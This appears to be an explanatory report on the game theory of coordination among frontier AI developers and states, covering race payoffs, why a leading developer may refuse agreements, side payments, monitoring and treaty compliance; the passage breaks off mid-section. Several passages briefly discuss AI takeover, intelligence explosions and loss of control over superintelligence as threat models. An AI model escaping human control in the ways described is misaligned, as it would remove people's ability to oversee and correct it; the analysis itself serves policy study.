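# Why leading AI developers may resist agreements that limit their lead, and how such agreements can be made worth joining

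## The coordination problem and the terms used to analyse it

Frontier AI developers are the companies and, in some analyses, the states that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete for customers, investment and strategic position, and each gains from moving quickly. Moving quickly also leaves less time to find out whether a new system is safe, and a serious failure could harm every developer and everyone else. A developer that slows down alone gives up some of the gains from speed and may fall behind rivals that do not slow down. Coordination is an attempt to reduce or remove this disadvantage by having several developers agree to slow down together or take on some other shared duty.

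In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing" the frontier, or slowing capability gains without stopping development so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Even with support in principle, an agreement is hard to reach because the leader, the developer with the most capable AI at the time of the choice, would have to give up more than the followers, the developers behind it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when a leader would join anyway.

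### What an agreement asks of a developer

A coordination mechanism is an arrangement under which several developers accept limits or duties they would not accept alone. The main kinds differ in how deeply they cut into a developer's freedom:

- Shared safety standards require every member to run the same tests and take the same precautions.
- Outside evaluators check the work from within. Amodei's proposal, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes, would give them offices, access badges and company laptops.
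- Limits on compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) or on the rate of progress restrict development itself. OpenAI's leaders want labs to agree how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.
- A joint pause halts capability work for a period while safety research continues.
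- A treaty commits states, which must then impose its terms on the developers under their jurisdiction.

These can overlap. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China write a pause into a treaty: they declare their compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Amodei ranks international deals from most to least feasible, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, then joint testing before release, and ending with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. This order suggests that he expects agreement to be harder when a duty more directly limits the lead.

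### One table, four games

A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player values each outcome. Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table uses payoffs from Gan's model, with A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
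| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers from assumptions chosen for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each player. Control over the technology is worth another 4, which the players split evenly unless one races alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if nobody races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing reduces a player's payoff by 0.8, and holding back reduces it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each player, and a mutual race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

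A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B holds back, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its own action alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to race, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement has to change the payoffs, because a bare promise to hold back achieves nothing when each player gains by breaking it, even if it is certain the other will keep its promise.

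Small changes to the numbers give three other games:

| Game | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chicken | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deadlock | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

In the stag hunt, or trust game, racing alone no longer beats mutual restraint, perhaps because a rushed system earns less. Each developer does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 44 percent likely to do the same. An agreement can work here largely through assurance, using measures such as inspections and open plans to raise each side's confidence above the threshold.

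Chicken arises when a mutual race is so dangerous that each player would rather yield to a racing rival than race too. If the players don't choose at random, the game has two equilibria, each with one player racing and the other yielding. Each wants the other to yield, so each gains by being the first to commit to racing and making sure the rival knows it. An agreement must prevent this contest and also keep members from exploiting each other's restraint. In deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so they have no bargain to strike unless someone changes the payoffs.

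*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are provisional, because the game depends on the payoffs and people disagree about those. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the argument for racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work) as a prisoner's dilemma. It then rejects that argument, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

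In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets a prize worth A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game with the structure of the stag hunt. When A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the threshold between the two games is c =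 2. Chicken cannot occur in this model because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country facing an accelerating rival gains no safety by holding back.

Deadlock can disappear in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each earn 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Over the whole race, each player earns 59 if both develop safely. If both develop unsafely, each expects to earn 68 multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out the winnings. Developing safely is therefore worth more to both once the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent.

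Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile for patient players, even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the game has no known last round, each player can respond to a rival's racing by racing in the next round. This threat is weaker in AI development because, as Abraham and colleagues model it, the arrival of AGI ends the game. A developer that expects to reach AGI soon has less reason to fear later retaliation.

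### Why a symmetric table hides the leader's choice

Each of these games is symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes nothing, so the table cannot represent one side being ahead. Abraham and colleagues list the omission of unequal payoffs among the limitations of their model. In a real race, the parties differ most in their outside option, which is what a developer expects to get if it stays out of the agreement.

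Suppose mutual restraint is still worth 2.5 to each side, but the leader expects to win a mutual race and values it at 2.8, while the follower values it at 0.8. The other payoffs are unchanged. The follower is in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome a binding agreement, but the leader is in deadlock and would refuse it. Yet mutual restraint is worth 5.0 to the two combined, while a mutual race is worth only 3.6. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that cooperation becomes more likely in such a case if the parties can redistribute the gains. Here, both would be better off than in a race if the follower gave the leader a side payment (a benefit such as money, technology or market access, given to a party so that it joins) worth more than 0.3 and less than 1.7.

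A firm's position in the race also affects what it does. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, only the leader holds back until the two firms are level. The firm that is behind always races, while the leader decides how far to go beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

The follower can also strain a deal. Gan finds that cooperation remains possible until 18.9 months into a three-year pause if the two countries would share control equally, but only until 2.9 months if the leader would hold 60 percent. The period is shorter because the follower, with a smaller share, gains less from cooperating and has more reason to advance in secret.

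### Joining and obeying

An agreement has to meet two conditions. The participation condition requires that joining and obeying be worth at least as much to a developer as its outside option, which is what it would get if there were no agreement. The compliance condition requires that a member gain more from obeying than from secretly cheating while the others obey.

A leader whose outside option is worth 2.8 will refuse a deal worth 2.5 however good the inspectors are, because inspection doesn't make the deal worth more to it than the race. A developer in the original table, with an outside option of 1.0, will readily sign but could then get 3.2 by racing in secret. Its problem is compliance, which detection can solve. In Gan's model, a cheat who is caught in time falls back to the mutual race and its payoff of 1.0, so a detection chance of about 32 percent lowers the expected value of cheating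 to 2.5, the value of the deal.

Meeting one of the two conditions can also make the other harder to meet, because inspection uses up some of what members gain by cooperating. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating 24 months into the pause would leave each country with a payoff of about 0.7, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so both would prefer no agreement.

Climate diplomacy has seen failures of both participation and compliance. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target and its government had given up on meeting it. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization. When the United States kept steel tariffs that the organization's panels had ruled against, the European Union prepared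 tariffs of its own, and the United States lifted its duties before those took effect. The United States never considered leaving, because membership brought trade benefits that others could deny to outsiders. Barrett adds a third requirement, that a treaty demand substantial action. The 1992 UN climate convention had nearly full membership and perfect compliance, but it did not oblige anyone to cut emissions. An AI agreement could likewise achieve high participation and compliance by requiring little of its members.

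### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, wrote about responsible development in general: whether companies keep up investment in safety while competing on everything else. Their rule for when a developer should cooperate weighs the payoffs in the table by trust. If p is the chance that the rival will cooperate, cooperation is rational when

p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (cooperate alone) > p × (defect alone) + (1 − p) × (both defect).

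Five factors that favour cooperation follow from it. High trust means a high p. Shared upside means a large payoff from mutual cooperation. Low exposure means losing little if the rival does not reciprocate, and low advantage means gaining little by exploiting a rival's cooperation. Shared downside means that mutual defection is bad for everyone. The exception is games like chicken, where more trust weakens the case for cooperating. With the chicken numbers above, A should hold back only if it thinks B's chance of holding back is below about 36 percent.

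Trust matters to both leaders and followers. The other four factors depend on whether a developer is leading or following, and shared downside probably differs most between the two. A leader may fear an accident and still value the race more than its rivals do, because it expects to win if no accident happens. Shared upside depends on the agreement's terms, since a pause that holds everyone in place preserves the lead, while a ceiling that followers can still advance towards erodes it.

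Exposure can be lower for the leader. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and that source fades as the gap closes. Askell and colleagues expect the collective action problem to be worst when the front-runners are close, and cite research suggesting that a wide gap gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. Being ahead therefore makes it easier for a developer to offer restraint for a while, but also makes a binding agreement less attractive.

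### Companies and states as players

"Leader" can mean a company or a state, and analysis of one applies only partly to the other. Companies that agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding against consumers, while states negotiating with each other do not face this obstacle. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver so that labs can coordinate. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

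Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce agreements between states, so the terms themselves must make compliance worthwhile. Companies, unlike states, are subject to governments that can enforce rules. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, one for nuclear power operators and one for chemical makers, and suggest that the nuclear scheme may have worked better because a public regulator could monitor it and impose sanctions. They also warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which limits what any one government can enforce.

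The actors' aims also differ. Fudenberg and Koh's firms maximise profit and care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also counted the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain. Gan's governments care about survival and their share of control. This difference affects what a side payment can achieve, because money can replace a company's lost sales but is a poor substitute for control to a government that fears its rival.

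The two kinds of race also happen at the same time. ABC News described American labs competing with the approval of a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. An agreement that every American lab would sign could therefore still fail the participation condition for the United States.

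## Why the leader may gain from the absence of an agreement

A leader that refuses an agreement isn't necessarily careless about danger or confused about its interests. It may expect to do better in the race than under the terms on offer. That expectation rests on four premises:

- The reward depends on rank, so coming first is worth far more than coming second.
- The lead will last long enough to matter.
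- The agreement would take more from the leader than from the developers behind it.
- The leader's own care will keep the danger acceptable.

A short calculation shows how wrong each premise would have to be before the leader changed its mind.

### When the leader refuses

Suppose the winner of the race gets 100 and the loser gets 0, and that both get 0 in a catastrophe. Let p be the leader's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, q the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and k the chance of catastrophe under an agreement. Racing is then worth 100 × p(1 − q) to the leader. An agreement that gives it a share s of the prize is worth 100 × s(1 − k). The leader joins only if

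s ≥ p(1 − q) / (1 − k).

This is the participation condition with the outside option written out, and it assumes that members obey the agreement. The table compares racing with an equal split between two parties.

| Case | p | q | k | Value of racing | Value of equal split | Least acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 64 | 47.5 | 0.67 |
| More dangerous race | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 40 | 47.5 | 0.42 |
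| Agreement adds no safety | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 64 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Weaker lead | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 44 | 47.5 | 0.46 |

In the starting example, the leader refuses an equal split, although the two sides together expect 95 from the agreement and only 80 from the race. It would need about 67 percent of the prize to join. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader would accept an equal split once the risk from the race, q, reached about 41 percent.

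If the agreement doesn't lower the danger, q and k are equal and cancel out, so the leader demands a share equal to its chance of winning. It will accept a smaller share only if it expects the agreement to improve safety.

Equal shares also become harder to accept as the number of parties grows. Among five developers, an equal split is worth 19 to each, so with the starting values of q and k, a leader with more than about a 24 percent chance of winning would rather race.

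Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply similar reasoning to a treaty between two major powers. The guarantees in the title come from a proposed secure processor on each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. The model gives an equal treaty a value of 1 and gives both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If winning is worth U(W) and a race has a chance P(doom) of ending in catastrophe, a side prefers to race when

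U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (its chance of winning) > 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the treaty and P(doom) is 10 percent, so a side races if its chance of winning exceeds about 74 percent. They argue that a side with an 80 percent chance may still join the treaty, given plausible values. With the example's values it would race, because racing would be worth 1.08 times as much as the treaty. It would join if P(doom) were above about 17 percent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39 times as much as the treaty.

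The result depends heavily on how much the leader values the share of the prize that an equal treaty would give its rival. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. If U(W) is 2, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning joins only if P(doom) exceeds 37.5 percent. They concede that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. Giving defeat a value above 0 makes racing somewhat more attractive, because a state that races and loses still keeps something.

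### A reward that depends on rank

States that care about being first usually believe that the best AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version of this belief, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies can have more ordinary reasons to want to be first. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards and access to new markets among the gains from being first, alongside strategic leverage and military advantage.

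They also note that a developer that comes second may benefit from the first one's work, which quickly weakens the leader's case against an agreement. Suppose the loser in the starting example gets 40 instead of 0, and the agreement divides the combined 140. The smallest share the leader would accept falls from 67 percent to 53 percent. Once the loser gets more than about 52, the leader accepts an equal split. The leader's case therefore depends on believing both that winning is valuable and that losing is bad.

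*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether winning the race would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that reaching some level gives a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. If progress is more continuous, dominance may require being many levels ahead, for example at level 30 when the rival is at level 15. Military strength may also depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a state would still have to manufacture.

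They use payoffs to show the effect of these doubts. In the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does.

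That conclusion is fragile because, with the final numbers, racing and restraint are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is better against a rival that races. Any doubt about the rival would therefore make racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that restraint also makes the rival less likely to race. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about China, which in their view does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The case for restraint depends more on this reply than on the revised payoffs, and the reply holds only if the rival can see the leader's restraint and believes that it will last.

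International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether states judge a deal by how much they gain or by whether they gain more than their partners. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) held that states care about both. Grieco's formula for a state's utility can be written as V − w(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and w is the weight it puts on the gap. Grieco was mainly concerned with states' fear of falling behind, but taken literally, the formula also implies that a state gains utility from being ahead.

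A leader that cares about its advantage over its rival may refuse a deal that would raise its own payoff. When q is 50 percent, the race is worth 40 to the leader and 10 to the follower, while an equal split gives each 47.5. The split therefore raises the leader's payoff by 7.5 but removes its 30-point advantage. A leader that looks only at its own payoff joins, but one that values each point of advantage at more than a quarter of a point of its own payoff refuses.

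Two replies to Grieco help show where this is likely to happen. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that concern over relative gains is strongest between two states and fades as the number of states grows. A state that turns down a useful deal to stay ahead of one partner loses ground to all the others that make deals. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) argued that relative gains matter when a rival could use them to attack without much harm to itself. If war would harm the attacker enough, even rivals can accept deals that help one more than the other.

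By these arguments, the United States and China are the hard case because there are only two of them and each fears what the other could do with an advantage. Several American labs competing for customers should find it easier to tolerate each other's gains. In Powell's argument, the leader's position also depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues report a disagreement about this. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them.

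### A lead that lasts long enough

In the starting example, a leader refuses an equal split only if its chance of winning is above about 59 percent. The developer with the best model today doesn't necessarily have such a high chance, because another developer may be ahead when the decisive systems arrive.

AI companies' leads over one another have been short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares these leads using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead as of July 2026, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

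The latest change of leader fits this pattern. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead represents about four months of progress. Yet by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the score, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the models at the top of the index.

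The index covers models that outsiders can test. A developer may have a much stronger private model and know that its lead is larger than it looks. It may also be wrong about this, since it can't see what its rivals are holding back. The public record gives a leading developer little reason to assume it will still be ahead in a year.

The American lead over China has been steadier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In September 2026, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training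 a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both reports are compatible with a gap that varies within its usual range.

The distribution of chips also favours the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. It is therefore much more plausible that the United States will keep its lead than that any one of its companies will.

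Even a steady lead may be too small to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. At the average rate of progress since September 2024, seven months of progress adds about eight points on the index. Epoch AI likens a gap of that size to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which did not amount to much of a strategic advantage. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months. A follower that falls far behind can start again from an open-weight model.

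Followers can also narrow the lead through theft or sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only the highest level would stop top-priority operations by well-resourced states. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that contain what the model has learned, can erase much of the lead if it has the skill to run and improve the model. If it can't steal them, it may sabotage the leader's data centres instead.

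Some of these doubts about the value of a lead would weaken if AI began to automate AI research. A few months could then bring far more progress than they do now, and a small lead could grow faster than followers can copy the leader's advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such an intelligence explosion is possible, but object that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no human would hold the advantage.

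*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If rivals' espionage works, they keep pace with the project. If it doesn't, they may attack the project before it succeeds. The paper argues that the project can avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals don't understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or rivals think they can win. If rivals don't understand the stakes, there is little reason to race them. A project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff would be hard to hide. And if the race is close enough to give rivals hope, the leader has no margin to use for safety.

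A pre-emptive attack is not certain, however. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A leader could thus seem safe for years, then face the greatest risk of attack just as it began to benefit from its lead.

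### An agreement that takes more from the leader

How much an agreement costs the leader depends largely on whether followers can catch up under it.

The model by Abraham and colleagues shows how much this matters. The first and second countries to reach AGI receive prizes A and B, and both bear a cost c if either accelerates. Suppose A is 10 and B is 2, as before, but the leader has an 80 percent chance of being first whenever both develop at the same pace, instead of an even chance. The leader then expects 8.4 if both hold back and 8.4 − c if both accelerate, so it prefers mutual restraint however small the danger is.

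Now suppose the agreement also gives the two countries even odds of being first. The leader expects a payoff of 6 from joining, so it refuses unless c is greater than 2.4. When it refuses, it does so because it would lose its lead, since the slower pace does not reduce its payoff.

A leader with a comfortable lead also has less to gain by breaking an agreement. In the example used earlier, if two equal countries are holding back and one accelerates, it can raise its chance of being first from 50 percent to 75 percent, a gain worth 2. A leader that already has an 80 percent chance can gain at most 20 points, worth 1.6. A follower has more room to improve its chances, so it may be the one that finds the agreement hard to keep.

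The same model offers another way to reduce the cost of restraint. In its repeated version, countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in every round before AGI arrives. Let C be a country's return when both hold back and F its return when it accelerates alone. If p is now the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and x is still a baseline country's chance of beating an accelerating rival, holding back is stable when

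((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

If AGI is far off, p is close to 1 and the left side shrinks towards zero. The comparison then depends on whether careful development earns more along the way than reckless development. If AGI seems close, the prize for being first matters most, so the leader will put less value on steady revenue from a shared slower pace.

A leader may refuse an agreement whose opening terms suit it because it fears what the members will decide later. Aarne and Petrie consider an international system in which a majority of members could change the limits on AI chips. Other states might use their votes to throttle the leader's chips or to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

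In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that some arrangement would be better than none but fight over which one. Many possible arrangements are efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another, but they divide the benefits differently. Krasner found that in telecommunications, powerful states used their power to determine who took part, the rules of bargaining and which arrangement was chosen.

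In the starting example, every division of the 95 points is efficient in this sense, so the leader has no reason to treat an equal split as the natural one. It can also reject one agreement while sincerely supporting another. A leader might favour limits on chip exports, which hold others back, and oppose a ceiling on capability that it would reach first. Its refusal is then part of the bargaining, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a refusal to accept any limit.

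### Danger the leader thinks it can control

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a developer's version of the last premise. Amodei argues that careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks "very small", so AI development isn't like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei also argues that a company at the front can do more to pull others towards good practice, though it accelerates the field too, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. As the head of a leading company, Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, but uses it to argue for slowing down. A developer that believes in its own care therefore doesn't have to refuse an agreement.

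A wide lead can make the premise more plausible, because the leader can give up some of it for safety. Suppose the leader in the starting example takes extra precautions that cut its chance of winning from 80 to 75 percent and the danger from 20 to 10 percent. Racing is now worth 67.5 to the leader instead of 64, and the smallest share it would accept rises to 71 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model leaves out the option of trading dominance for safety and so somewhat overstates how stable agreements would be.

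But the leader's precautions apply only to its own systems. Suppose it reduces its own chance of causing a catastrophe to 5 percent, while its rivals together have an independent 16 percent chance of causing one. The total chance of a catastrophe is still about 20 percent. An agreement offers a way to change the rivals' behaviour, which is the only way to reduce the risk they create.

Technical care also does little about some of the dangers. *Against racing to AGI* lists five: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Alignment, the work of making AI act as its developers intend, directly addresses only the first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to build or release. Those tests are of little use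 to a developer that can't risk stopping.

Faster progress also makes safety work more difficult. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that better AI can speed up safety research. That may be true of technical work, but legislation, negotiations with a rival and public debate are harder to speed up.

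Katzke and Futerman argue that the more strongly a leader believes AI will give it a decisive advantage, the more reason it has to fear winning one. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals would have time to match gradual progress. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system, and a system that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if nobody controlled it. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

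This is a strong argument about states that want AI for military dominance. It applies less to a company that wants a larger share of the market, since commercial success doesn't require a system that can defeat armies. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and in the starting example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would still refuse an equal split if that risk were 35 percent. The argument is stronger when it also covers the leader's chance of winning. If theft and sabotage reduce that chance to 65 percent, about a 27 percent risk of losing control is enough to make the leader accept.

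Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival still builds superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes that building it carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and that a Chinese success would be as bad as a loss of control. Building is then the safer choice, and a warning about the 10 percent risk will not change the decision.

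If the United States came to believe that China had less than a 10 percent chance of building, it would be safer to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do so. The numbers are illustrative, and a leader that puts a higher value on racing alone would need much more assurance that its rival will hold back.

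### What the leader gains by waiting

A leader can also delay an agreement without rejecting it. In the meantime, the leader's own tests, safeguards and release practices may become the ones that others copy. Customers build products around its systems, and governments that want to write rules turn to the company with the most experience. By the time formal talks begin, changing these arrangements could be expensive for everyone else. The leader would then already have some of what it would otherwise have had to bargain for.

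Waiting may also bring the leader a better bargain, though it can't count on this. With the starting values of q and k, a leader with a 60 percent chance of winning needs about half of the prize to join. If its chance rises to 80 percent, it can demand two thirds. But the 60 percent estimate already reflects the chances that its position will improve or worsen, so if the estimate is sound, the gains and losses from waiting should balance on average. Delay raises the leader's expected bargaining power only if it has good reason to think its prospects are better than its rivals believe.

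Another reason to wait is that the leader may be able to race if its lead grows and sign if its lead shrinks. The leader in the last row of the table has a 55 percent chance of winning. An equal split is worth 47.5 to it and racing is worth 44, so it would sign if it had to choose today. Suppose that in a year its chance of winning will be either 75 or 35 percent, with equal probability. It would race at 75 percent, which is worth 60, and sign at 35 percent, which is worth 47.5. Waiting is therefore worth 53.75 on average if the year adds no danger. About a 12 percent chance of catastrophe during that year would cancel the gain.

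The calculation also assumes that the equal split will still be on offer later, which is doubtful. In the bad case, the rival has a 65 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 52 to the rival, so it refuses the equal split for the same reason a strong leader would. The former leader has to race with poor odds, which is worth only 28 to it. This lowers the average value of waiting to 44, 3.5 less than signing at the start.

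## When shared danger makes the leader prefer restraint

The refusal condition compares a race with an agreement and takes the danger of each as given. But a leader can also slow down on its own. If that lowers the danger enough, the leader may prefer restraint whatever the follower does, and the follower then becomes the obstacle to an agreement. Models of AI races differ on when this happens, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much one developer's restraint reduces the danger to everyone.

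### How a clear lead can pay for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model of developers who cut safety to win an AI race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

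Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so competing is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stops competing if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety at Δ/e and still win.

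When the enmity e is 1, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster, a lead of 0.8 leaves 20 percent, and a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows. Near-ties are dangerous because the leader would lose its place by taking even a small precaution.

More information can also make the race more dangerous. If two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities that vary between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither knows any team's capability, including its own. When both teams know both capabilities, it is about 67 percent, because they can see when the race is close. With five teams, the figures rise to 80 and 83 percent.

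In this model, leaders are cautious only when their lead is large enough to allow it. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so no team considers defeat worse than disaster. But they also give disaster the same value for every team and never make it much worse than defeat by a hated rival. Describing a leader that fears disaster far more than defeat requires a different model.

### A leader that pauses while the follower races

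Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
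- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm to each state if superintelligence escapes control, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes it less certain that the more capable state will win.

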